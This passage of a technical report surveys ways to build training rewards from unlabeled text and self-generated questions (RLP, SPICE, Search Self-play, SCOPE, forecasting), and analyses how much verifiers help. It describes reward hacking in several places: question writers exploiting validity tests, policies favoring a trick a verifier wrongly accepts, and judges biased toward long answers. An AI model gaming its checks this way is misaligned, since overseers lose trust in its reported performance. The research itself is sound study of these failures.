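The second thought doesn't help, but it still has a positive advantage because the average thought does harm. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing that moving probability toward the least harmful thought raises the expected reward.

The baseline cancels out of training, because all four rewards subtract the same log p̄ and the method then subtracts their mean. If the baseline were 0.10 instead of 0.05, every reward would fall by 0.69 and no advantage would change. Hatamizadeh and colleagues claim that the baseline's slow movement helps prevent reward hacking, and they report average scores from 38.8% to 39.5% for four update speeds. Under their published formulas, the baseline's update speed cannot affect how the model is trained, so those differences must be chance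 unless the code differs from the formulas.

The reward still depends on the policy's own probability for the author's token. RLP is therefore not grounded in the strict sense, because the same thought can earn a different reward after the policy changes. Hatamizadeh and colleagues respond to the worry about self-reference by noting that the target is always the token in the corpus, and that more confidence in a wrong token lowers the reward. This is a good reply to the problem with voting, because the policy influences the size of the reward but cannot change which token counts as right.

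The main experiment used RLP to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of general pretraining text and compared it with ordinary training on the same text. The published math averages divide the sum of five scores by six. With that corrected, the overall average over math and science tests was 31.9% for the original model, 32.9% after ordinary training and 38.1% after RLP. All three models then went through identical supervised training and RLVR, which raised their averages to 41.6%, 42.2% and 44.9% and cut RLP's lead by about half.

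A second set of runs compared computation, using an average without AIME:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Text | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% |
| Ordinary training, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Ordinary training, similar computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

The comparison on equal text is unfair to ordinary training, which received only about 28 updates because its batches held 6 million tokens, while RLP received 200. The 6-billion-token run, which roughly matches RLP's computation, is a better control, and RLP still scored 5.3 points higher. Hatamizadeh and colleagues match computation by counting a generated token as equal to a training token, and they say this overstates the computation used for generation. But RLP also trains on the tokens it generates, so by their own estimates each one takes about a third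 more computation than an ordinary training token.

All four rows concern Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of questions and answers. RLP reached 41.7% with academic papers, which are closer to ordinary text, so its gains do not depend entirely on question-and-answer data.

The largest reported gain came from a 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. RLP on 250 million tokens gave an average of 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for a version trained conventionally on slightly more text. After both versions received the same further training, the lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Standard later training must therefore also supply much of what RLP added, such as reasoning before answering.

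Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP averaged 42.9% and RPT 35.7%. A graded reward plausibly helps a weak model, which would otherwise often get zero reward on all eight attempts in a group. But RPT's developers had designed and tested it on a model that could already reason.

Computation limits how much of the text in these experiments can provide rewards, so the amount of reward is much smaller than the amount of text suggests. RLP scores one random token per document and generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for each scored token. In 200 steps of 512 documents, it scored about 102,000 tokens out of 170 million.

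### When several continuations are good

One of Dong and colleagues' examples stops after "go over some", where the next word could reasonably be "examples", "steps" or "methods". Suppose writers choose these words 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. A policy that always predicts "examples" earns an average exact-match reward of 0.40, while a policy that predicts the words in their true proportions earns 0.345. A reward of 0 or 1 therefore favors the most common continuation and discourages the others, even though they are also reasonable.

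RLP's reward does not have this effect. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on "examples" is penalized heavily whenever an author writes "steps", so the best prediction matches how often authors use each word. The reward from any single document is still noisy because it depends on which suitable word the author happened to choose.

Selecting uncertain positions makes this problem more common for RPT. A token can have high entropy because it takes reasoning to work out, such as the result of a calculation, or because several words would fit equally well. The filter keeps both kinds of token, but reasoning can help predict only the first kind.

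RLPT's judge accepts different wordings of the author's sentence, but not a different sentence that would fit just as well. If the author's next sentence gives an example and the policy predicts a definition, the reward is 0.

Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, replace the judge with a graded measure of similarity. Their method, REFINE, trains models that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The policy writes k tokens without reasoning first, and the method compares its internal activations (hidden states) for those tokens with its activations for the author's:

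$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\left(h^{\text{pred}}_{t+j},\,h^{\text{true}}_{t+j}\right)$$

The measure is meant to give "automobiles move quickly" credit when the author wrote "cars are fast", but it compares tokens position by position. If the policy writes "most cars are fast", the extra word puts every later word one position off.

The activations come from the policy, so the same continuation can receive a different reward later in training. In principle, the policy could raise every reward by making its activations for all text more alike. REFINE also trains on the ordinary next-token loss, which counteracts this because a model needs distinct activations to predict distinct tokens. On one set of questions about several documents, a 760-million-parameter model scored 13.2% after ordinary training and 14.7% after REFINE. When exact recall matters more, Hwang and colleagues use a reward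 that counts matching tokens, added to the similarity or in its place.

### Reconstructing an input

A policy can also transform a text and then recover the original, rather than continue it. DuPO (He et al.) pairs a main task with a reverse task. In the main task, the policy produces an output from an unlabeled input. In the reverse task, it tries to reconstruct the input from that output, and the quality of the reconstruction is the reward.

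For example, the policy can translate an English sentence into French and back, and the trainer compares the result with the original. A translation that drops half the sentence will usually fail this test. But if the policy translates "library" as "librairie", which means "bookshop", and then translates "librairie" back as "library", the reconstruction is perfect even though the French is wrong. Copying the English unchanged would also allow perfect reconstruction, unless another rule forbids it.

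The original sentence is fixed, but the policy translates in both directions. An error in the return translation can therefore cancel a matching error in the first translation, and training can reinforce both. Using a frozen model for the return translation would prevent the policy from adapting that step to new errors, but would not remove errors that both models share.

*SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using images. A program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for naming the angle. In other tasks, the policy puts four shuffled pieces back in order, says which quarter of an image a piece came from, or decides whether two altered images have the same source. Because the program made the change, the right answer is known exactly. The only ambiguity is in the image itself, since a round plate photographed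 from above may have no visible upright position.

Such a reward can be sound but teach a model little that helps on other tasks. The table shows the average accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on MMBench, a test of image understanding.

| Training task | MMBench |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Rotation | 80.4% |
| Position of a piece | 80.1% |
| Shuffled pieces | 77.8% |
| Same source or not | 69.3% |

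Three tasks improved the model and one made it worse, although a program could check all four. Guo and colleagues suspect that the harmful task was too easy, and altering the images more strongly recovered much of the lost performance. In a separate comparison, training on the benchmark's gold labels reached 84.9%, while the best of their tasks reached 81.4%. Choosing a good task required a labeled benchmark, because it was impossible to tell from the reward alone which task would transfer.

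### Agreement with authors, not truth

When a model is rewarded for predicting or reconstructing raw text, its output can be checked only against what the author wrote. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls this reward a "pseudo-reward" because raw corpora offer no objective verification. An image-rotation puzzle, by contrast, has a right answer because a program created it.

In some text, predicting what the author wrote is nearly the same as being correct. If a textbook has reached 3x = 12, the next line is very likely x = 4, and a policy that does the algebra will predict it. In other text, the policy predicts better by reasoning about the author than about the subject. In the example that stops after "go over some", the model's reasoning covers what teaching materials usually contain and how the document uses headings. Dong and colleagues regard this as a sign of deeper understanding. The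 reasoning about the document is good, but it contains almost no mathematics.

A model can recite a memorized passage without reasoning. If all eight rollouts recite it correctly, their rewards are equal and GRPO provides no learning signal, which wastes computation but does no harm. If six recite it and two reason their way to a sensible alternative, the update favors recitation. RLP gives little reward for reasoning about memorized text, because when the model already predicts a token with a probability of 0.98, the reward is at most about 0.02.

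RPT's entropy filter removes passages that its small model has memorized, but the much larger policy may have memorized others. A correct next token in those passages is weak evidence of reasoning. Competition math carries this risk because its problems and solutions have been on public websites for years. The earlier experiments with random rewards showed that some Qwen models can complete many published test problems from memory.

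False statements are more serious, because the reward can penalize a policy for predicting a true statement. Many websites repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Suppose 90 of 100 documents with similar openings repeat the myth and 10 correct it. With an exact-match reward, predicting the myth earns an average of 0.90 and predicting the correction earns 0.10.

RLP also favors the myth. Suppose that without reasoning, the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the myth and 0.1 to the correction, and that sound reasoning changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The reward is ln(0.2/0.9) = −1.50 on the 90 documents with the myth and ln(0.8/0.1) = +2.08 on the 10 with the correction. The average is −1.15, so training discourages the sound reasoning.

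Typos and careless slips mostly average out over many documents, but more text does not correct a shared misconception, because many people repeat the same error and a larger sample of the web contains more copies of it.

Context can limit the damage. A good predictor learns to expect different claims from a neuroscientist's article than from a page that sells memory pills. A model that predicts a myth on the sales page will not necessarily repeat it when a user asks. That depends on later training and on how closely the user's question resembles the pages with the myth. The experiments with RPT, RLPT and RLP do not settle this, because their benchmarks mostly test math, science and general knowledge rather than popular misconceptions.

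Rewards from text can still correct errors that voting cannot, such as consistently expanding a − (b − c) as a − b − c. Algebra textbooks almost always write a − b + c, so a reward based on their text will favor the right expansion whenever the policy produces it. Such a reward can remove only mistakes that the model does not share with the text's authors.

This protection also depends on the text's authors being independent of the model. If earlier language models wrote part of the corpus, the reward for predicting that part is a reward for matching those models' output. If one of them is the policy's predecessor, the reward resembles one from the frozen copy described earlier, because the target includes the predecessor's errors.

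Those errors cannot grow through the target within one training run, because the documents are fixed, but they can grow across several generations of models. A model makes a mistake, people publish its output, a crawler collects the pages, and the next model is rewarded for predicting the mistake. This is a slower version of the voting loop that runs through the web. How much it matters depends on how much model-written text enters the corpus and how many errors people correct before publishing it.

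A trainer could reduce the risk by using only older documents or carefully edited sources, but that leaves less text. Li and colleagues developed RLPT because the supply of high-quality text is already growing too slowly.

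## Rewards from questions written out of documents

Predictions of raw text are hard to score because a good continuation often differs from what the author wrote. Short answers are easier to check. If a passage gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 km, a model can write a question about that fact and a program can compare any reply with the number, so people don't have to write the training questions or answers.

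*SPICE* (Self-Play In Corpus Environments; Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the main example of this approach. In self-play, a model trains by competing against itself. Here, one policy plays two roles. As question writer, it reads a document and produces a question q with a reference answer a*, which this report calls the *key*. As solver, it tries to answer q without the document.

### Why the solver does not see the document

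Liu and colleagues blame two problems for the failures of self-play without documents. Errors compound when a model trains on its own questions and answers, as the falling accuracy of R-Zero's labels suggests. The question writer and the solver also have the same knowledge, which leads to simple and repetitive questions.

A question writer that can see the source document has an advantage over a solver that can't. Suppose a model answering from memory gives the Moon's diameter correctly in 30% of attempts and gives one particular wrong figure in 50%. Majority voting would reward the wrong figure. When the model can see the passage, it only has to copy the number, which it might do correctly 98% of the time. The answer key is then far more reliable than the solver's answers, even though the same model produced both. If the solver could also see the passage, it would only practice copying.

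The solver's reward is

$$r_R(\hat a,a^*)=\mathbb{1}[\hat a=a^*]$$

where â is its answer and a program makes the comparison. This reward is not grounded in the strict sense, because an updated policy could read the same passage, write the same question and extract a different key. The text stays fixed, but the policy still decides what the text implies.

### Paying for questions of medium difficulty

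The question writer earns the most when the solver succeeds half the time. For each question, the solver gives eight answers. If a proportion p of them match the key, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. The question writer's reward is

$$r_C=\exp\left(-\frac{\left(p(1-p)-0.25\right)^2}{2\times 0.01}\right)$$

| Answers that match the key | Variance | Question writer's reward |
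|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.04 |

The formula treats easy and hard questions alike, so a pass rate of 80% also earns 0.67. A question that a program cannot parse earns −0.1. Questions of medium difficulty suit the solver's training because a group of answers with identical rewards produces no update. As the solver improves, familiar questions become too easy and earn less, so the question writer has to make harder ones.

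Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the scale of the solar system, which gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. After 50 training steps, the question written from this passage was "What is the diameter of the Moon?" After 480 steps, it was a multiple-choice question about an alien moon that has the same diameter as ours, is 374,000 km from its planet, and exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The solver had to work out how far away the star is.

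Early in training, the solver guessed that stars might be 1,000 times farther away than moons and chose 374 million km. Later, it reasoned that the two objects look the same size if the ratio of diameter to distance is the same for both:

$$d=374{,}000\times\frac{1{,}391{,}000}{3{,}475}\approx 149.7\text{ million km}$$

It then chose the nearest option, 149.6 million km, which was the key.

The example also has flaws. The key is the passage's figure for the distance from Earth to the Sun, so a solver that remembers this figure could pick the right option without calculating. The correct calculation gives a slightly different number from the key. Multiple choice hides the difference, but the program would have marked the correct result wrong if the question had been free-form and required an exact number.

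### How much the documents add

The main experiment used 20,000 documents, half from a collection of mathematical web pages and half from general text. The question writer had up to 1,024 attempts per document to produce a valid question. Training ran for 640 iterations on each of four base models, two of them from outside the Qwen family. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks, seven in math and four in general reasoning.

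| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B question writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

R-Zero writes questions without documents, and Absolute Zero sets itself programming tasks that a computer can check. The fifth column shows results for a larger model that wrote questions from documents but was not updated during training. It presumably read the documents more accurately than the small models did, but its questions produced smaller gains than R-Zero with both 8B models. Access to documents was evidently not enough, and adapting the questions to the solver also mattered.

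A direct test of the corpus supports the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8 to 43.9 when the question writer had documents and to 40.7 when it did not, so about 60% of the gain did not depend on documents. Some of that 60% may have come from learning to finish and format an answer. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, for instance, R-Zero raised the same model from 72.6% to 90.5% without any documents, and SPICE reached 92.7%.

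Some of the published scores warrant caution. In 19 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark, SPICE's reported score exactly equals the best score among the alternatives. Ties are likely on a test with few problems, but they also occur on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions, and the paper does not explain them. The paper also compares four rewards for the question writer, but the scores listed for Absolute Zero's reward repeat those of the complete Absolute Zero method on all 11 benchmarks, so they are not credible as a separate test of the reward. The fairest comparison is with R-Zero's reward, which scored 43.6, compared with 44.9 for SPICE's variance reward. Both rewards peak at a 50% pass rate.

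Liu and colleagues conclude that a mix of math and general documents works best overall, with an average score of 44.9 against 43.2 for math documents alone. But their individual scores for math documents average 45.0, not 43.2. Similarly, their scores for free-form questions alone average 45.1 rather than the published 43.7, which puts them slightly above the mix of free-form and multiple-choice questions. The choice of documents mainly changes which skills improve. Math documents alone gave 53.4 on math and 29.8 on general reasoning, while the mix of documents gave 50.6 and 35.0.

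### When the key is wrong

SPICE does not independently check that the answer key is right. A question counts as valid if a program can parse it. The question writer's prompt includes instructions to quote the relevant passages, solve the question, and, for free-form questions, confirm that only one answer is possible. But the same model that may have misread the document carries out these instructions.

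The harm from a wrong key depends on how often the solver gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 15 and the key is 12. If none of the solver's eight answers is 12, every solver reward is 0 and the solver's weights do not change. The question writer's variance reward is then only 0.04, which filters out such errors. If four answers are 12 and four are 15, the question writer receives the maximum reward of 1.00, and the update moves the solver from 15 toward 12.

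An ambiguous question can earn just as much. For example, Venus takes 243 Earth days to rotate once, but about 117 pass between one sunrise and the next, so a solver asked for the length of a day on Venus may split evenly between the two figures. The question writer then earns 1.00, and training discourages a defensible answer. If nobody could know or work out the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing still succeeds 25% of the time, which earns the question writer 0.82.

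Liu and colleagues do not report how often the answer keys were wrong. When a solver frozen at step 200 answered questions from later in the question writer's training, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. They interpret this as evidence that the questions got harder, but more wrong keys would also lower the pass rate. In the reverse test, later solvers raised the pass rate on questions from the step-200 question writer from 55% to 85%. A solver cannot predict random errors in a key it never sees, so most of those keys were probably right, unless the solver had learned to make the same mistakes.

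The nearest measurement comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which the large model DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 745,000 questions with answers from news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article did not clearly support the proposed answer. Those questions also had to concern future events, so a similar check might reject fewer of SPICE's questions. But much smaller models wrote SPICE's questions, and no second model screened them.

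### Starting from an answer someone has already found

One way to avoid extracting a wrong answer is to start with the answer and write a question for it. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains models that use a search engine this way. The question writer receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver then has to find the answer through its own searches.

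The question writer's reward is the solver's failure rate:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_{\text{solve}}^{\,j}$$

If the solver succeeds once in five attempts, the question writer earns 0.8. Unlike SPICE's reward, this one is highest when the solver always fails, so on its own it would encourage impossible questions. Lu and colleagues therefore first test whether a model can reach the intended answer from the documents the question writer found, without searching. If it can't, they discard the question.

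The question writer can still exploit this test. If it has retrieved five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The answer is obvious from those five pages, but a solver with the whole encyclopedia cannot know which five people the question means. To discourage this, Lu and colleagues mix unrelated documents into the test. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

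| Test of each question | Simple questions | Questions with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Retrieved documents only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| With 1 unrelated document | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8% | 35.9% |

Testing the questions helped clearly on simple ones. On questions with several steps, the scores rise and fall with no clear pattern, so the advantage of four unrelated documents may be partly chance. By default, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct ran the test. It is much larger than most of the models in training, so the system did not rely entirely on its own judgment.

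With this test in place, the share of questions that passed rose from near zero to about 50% during training. When Lu and colleagues gave each failed question a reward of −0.1 instead of 0, the question writer's output became more random and the share of valid questions fell toward zero. The solver's reward kept rising, but only because the solver was practicing repeatedly on a small, fixed pool of old questions. SPICE uses the same penalty without such a collapse, possibly because it compares several attempts at each document, so a valid question still stands out, while this version of Search Self-play updated the question writer on a single attempt.

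Search Self-play raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5% to 49.5%. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2%. The solver soon correctly answered about 90% of the fixed question writer's questions, and its scores on two benchmarks then began to fall.

The paper overstates its case when it describes these gains as achieved without supervision. The 50,000 starting answers are gold labels separated from their questions. They came from public training sets, including those of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two of the seven benchmarks. *SearchMaster* (2026) makes the related objection that a list of predefined answers limits which tasks the question writer can explore.

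Nemotron-CrossThink relies on existing answers more directly, since it reuses answers from the web as labels. This saves the cost of new labels, but it makes the method closer to ordinary RLVR than to learning from unlabeled text, and any mistakes in the original answers carry over.

In SEAL (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage, writes notes about it, and updates its weights on those notes. The reward depends on how well the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The notes need no labels, but the reward used them in the main reading experiment, where the questions came from an existing dataset with human-written answers. If a model wrote the questions and answers from the passage instead, SEAL would have the same risk of wrong answer keys as SPICE.

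### Grading open-ended answers

Many useful tasks have no short answer. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, extend the approach to summaries, plans, long explanations and other writing. The question writer turns a Wikipedia article into a task, and the solver works on it with a search tool. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as judge. It reads the article, writes a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria for a good response, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. The rubric score is

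$$g=\frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where b_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. All the weights w_k are 1 in the experiments, so a response that meets three of five criteria scores 0.6. The question writer's reward peaks when the average score is 0.5 and falls in a straight line to 0 at either extreme.

The frozen judge shares the policy's initial errors, but its grading for a given task and rubric is grounded because it has information that the solver lacks. For example, if the article gives a date that the starting model hasn't learned, the judge can put the date in the rubric, and the solver has to find it by searching.

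The table shows average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by a separate language model. The comparison method trained on about 9,000 prompts from existing collections, using rubrics from stronger models but the same frozen judge.

| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

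SCOPE roughly matched training on curated prompts. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the question writer after the first round, Qwen3-8B scored only 40.5, because the tasks became too easy.

These results depend on two safeguards. The first checks that each task is about the source article and names things the solver can identify. Without these checks, the question writer drifted toward generic tasks that ignored the article but still received medium scores, and Qwen3-8B's final score was 37.4. The second penalizes long answers, because the judge tends to score them higher. Without the penalty, the solver cut its reasoning short to leave room for a longer answer, and its final score was 32.8.

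Both scores are below the untrained model's 37.7, but neither problem was obvious in the first two of three rounds. The full method, with both safeguards, kept improving through six rounds and reached 44.8, although the last round added only 0.4 points. Even that run lasted only 120 steps for each role.

The quality of the rubric mattered more than the skill of the grader. Changing the grader's size from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters moved the average by only 0.7 points, while using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8. The small model often left out facts specific to the article, so almost any response on the topic could meet its criteria, and even a grader that applied them correctly could not tell good responses from mediocre ones.

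### Letting later events settle the answer

Chandak and colleagues train models to forecast events. A language model reads a news article and writes a question that someone could have asked before the event. For example, an article from July 2025 led to the question of who would become Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. The policy has to answer using only its own knowledge and older news.

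Here the event determines the answer, so the policy cannot influence the answer key, which a different model extracts from the article. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence, and by that standard this key is stronger than SPICE's. Training can still discourage sound reasoning on a single question, for example when that reasoning gives one candidate a 70% chance of winning and another candidate wins. These errors should mostly average out over many unrelated events.

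A more serious danger is *leakage*, in which information about the outcome reaches the policy. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, for instance in the background text. A second model rewrote or rejected these questions, which removed about 90% of the leaks, and a search for the exact answer caught the rest. Further filters, including one that removed questions with numerical answers, left about 52,000 questions from 248,000 articles.

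Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for clues in the question. After leaks were removed, training on 30,000 questions improved the model. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters improved it more.

News supplied as context can leak the outcome too. Search engines do not reliably prevent this, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. Chandak and colleagues instead use monthly snapshots of the news and provide only articles published at least a month before the question resolves. The final test covers May to August 2025, after the release of the Qwen3 models, and uses different news outlets from the training set.

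Some training questions concern events from early 2024, and nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly when Qwen3's training data ends, so the model may have remembered a few outcomes instead of forecasting them. This could weaken the training, but it would not give the model an unfair advantage on the later test.

Chandak and colleagues also checked the answer keys by giving Qwen3-32B each question with its source article. The model's answers matched 95% of the keys in the final training set. This shows that the articles support most of the keys, but the check did not test whether the articles were correct. For the test set, a stronger model wrote 1,000 questions, and another model with a search tool confirmed the answers to 85% of them. After further filtering and manual review, 302 questions remained.

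The policy gives an answer y and a probability q that it is right. If y* is the true outcome, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] & \text{if } y \text{ matches } y^*\\ -q^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first 1 rewards accuracy. The rest is a version of the Brier score, which measures how well stated probabilities match results. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the policy states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q². This is highest when q = p, so the policy does best by reporting its real confidence.

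The accuracy term encourages the policy to attempt hard questions. With the Brier score alone, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 earned by answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained that way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the accuracy term, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding accuracy alone made the stated probabilities so unreliable that the Brier score fell below 0, which is worse than if the model had always stated zero confidence.

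On the final test, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 15 times as many parameters, although some larger models answered more accurately. Its stated probabilities also became more reliable on general science and knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting.

Each new generation of models needs questions about more recent events, because a question tests a model's memory if the model has trained on text about the event. Articles that report an event late cause a similar problem, because earlier coverage may already have revealed the result. Chandak and colleagues used a model with a search tool to look for the earliest date on which each test-set answer was known, but they considered this too expensive for the training set.

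## What it means that checking is easier than producing

Rewards based on documents need a text that already contains the answer or the continuation, but for some tasks a verifier can judge a proposed answer from the question alone. The usual argument for rewards from a verifier is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. People use this to mean either that checking an answer takes fewer computational steps than finding one, or that a particular model makes fewer mistakes judging answers than writing them. Even on a task where checking takes fewer steps, a model may judge answers no more accurately than it writes them.

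### Fewer steps to check than to find

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. If the player must use all of four given numbers, there are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 ways to choose the three operations and 5 ways to place the parentheses, so there are up to 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 written expressions. Checking one takes a single evaluation. For example, if the numbers are 3, 6, 8 and 25 and the target is 61, a program can confirm 25 × 3 − 8 − 6 by performing three operations and checking that each number appears once.

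The search grows much faster than the check:

| Numbers, all used | Written expressions | Operations needed to check one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,680 | 3 |
| 5 | 430,080 | 4 |
| 6 | 30,965,760 | 5 |

Many of these expressions are equivalent, such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3, so a good search program examines far fewer. As with the integral described earlier, the reward needs no gold label.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the idea precise with the class *NP*. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every instance x with the answer "yes" has a *certificate* w, a short piece of evidence that a program V can check quickly:

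$$x\text{ is a yes-instance}\iff \exists\, w:\ |w|\le q(|x|)\ \text{ and }\ V(x,w)=1$$

Here |x| is the length of the instance, q is a polynomial, and V runs in time polynomial in |x|. If the question is whether any expression reaches the Countdown target, the certificate is an expression that does.

The class *P* contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, cite the distinction between P and NP when they write that for many problems finding a solution is provably harder than checking one, but nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most researchers believe they do.

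Even with a proof, we would know little about typical cases, because the theory concerns the hardest instances as problems get larger. Sudoku on grids of any size is hard in this sense, yet a 4×4 grid has only 288 valid fillings, which a computer can try almost instantly. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. But most whole numbers have a small factor that is easy to find, and half are divisible by 2, so cryptographers have to choose hard instances deliberately.

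Certificates also work only for "yes" answers. If no expression reaches the target, evaluating one expression cannot prove that, and the obvious way to confirm it is to check every possible expression.

### How much a verifier improves a model's outputs

The number of steps in a check does not determine whether a language model will carry them out correctly. To measure that, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use a verifier g to filter or reweight the outputs of a generator f. If U is the average quality of a set of outputs, the *generation–verification gap* is

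$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=U(f_g)-U(f),\qquad f_g(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w\big(g(x,y)\big)$$

where w turns the verifier's score into a weight. In the simplest case, accepted outputs have a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, so f_g contains only accepted outputs. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could gain by checking its own work.

Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 outputs, it accepts 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted outputs are therefore right, and the gap is 36 points. If q is the share of outputs that are right, a the acceptance rate for right outputs and b the rate for wrong ones, then

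$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}-q=\frac{q(1-q)(a-b)}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

When a and b are equal, the gap is zero, because the verifier removes right and wrong outputs in the same proportion. The table compares four verifiers for a model that is right 30% of the time.

| Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct verdicts | Accepted outputs that are right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
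| 90% | 20% | 83% | 66% | +36 |
| 30% | 1% | 78% | 93% | +63 |
| 10% | 10% | 66% | 30% | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 48% | 18% | −12 |

The verifier that accepts 10% of everything gives the correct verdict two times out of three, but only because most outputs are wrong and it rejects nearly all of them. A verifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. One of the measures that Davidson and colleagues define has this problem, because it subtracts the model's accuracy as a generator from its accuracy in judging its own outputs. A model that is right 10% of the time and rejects everything would judge with 90% accuracy and have a gap of 80 points, even though the filter would leave no outputs. For their main results, they avoid the problem by using a measure that gives right and wrong candidates equal weight.

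### From acceptance rates to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the reward, so right outputs receive a on average and wrong ones receive b. In the first example, the average reward is 0.41, and subtracting it gives right outputs an average advantage of +0.49 and wrong ones −0.21. The difference between these advantages is a − b, or 0.70, whatever the group mean. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ, the difference becomes J/σ.

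The best filter is therefore not always the best reward. The strict verifier in the second row of the table leaves the purest set of outputs, but its J is only 0.29 because it gives no reward to most correct outputs. With GRPO's division, the difference in advantage is 0.98 for the strict verifier and 1.42 for the more generous one.

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that accuracy rises toward 100% if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and falls toward zero if J is negative. Verifier errors that leave J above zero slow learning but don't change the accuracy it eventually reaches. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added errors to the rewards, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The theory assumes that the model sometimes produces a right answer.

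Which wrong outputs the verifier accepts also matters. If the 20% it accepts all use one trick, like the one described earlier, J is still 0.70. But the trick gets an average reward of 1 and a right answer only 0.9, so long training favors the trick. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such systematic errors on a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning was slower, stopped early or collapsed, and neither J nor the overall error rate predicted the outcome well.

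J can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The verifier also wrongly rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Its reward would be weakest on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

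### Measurements of the gap

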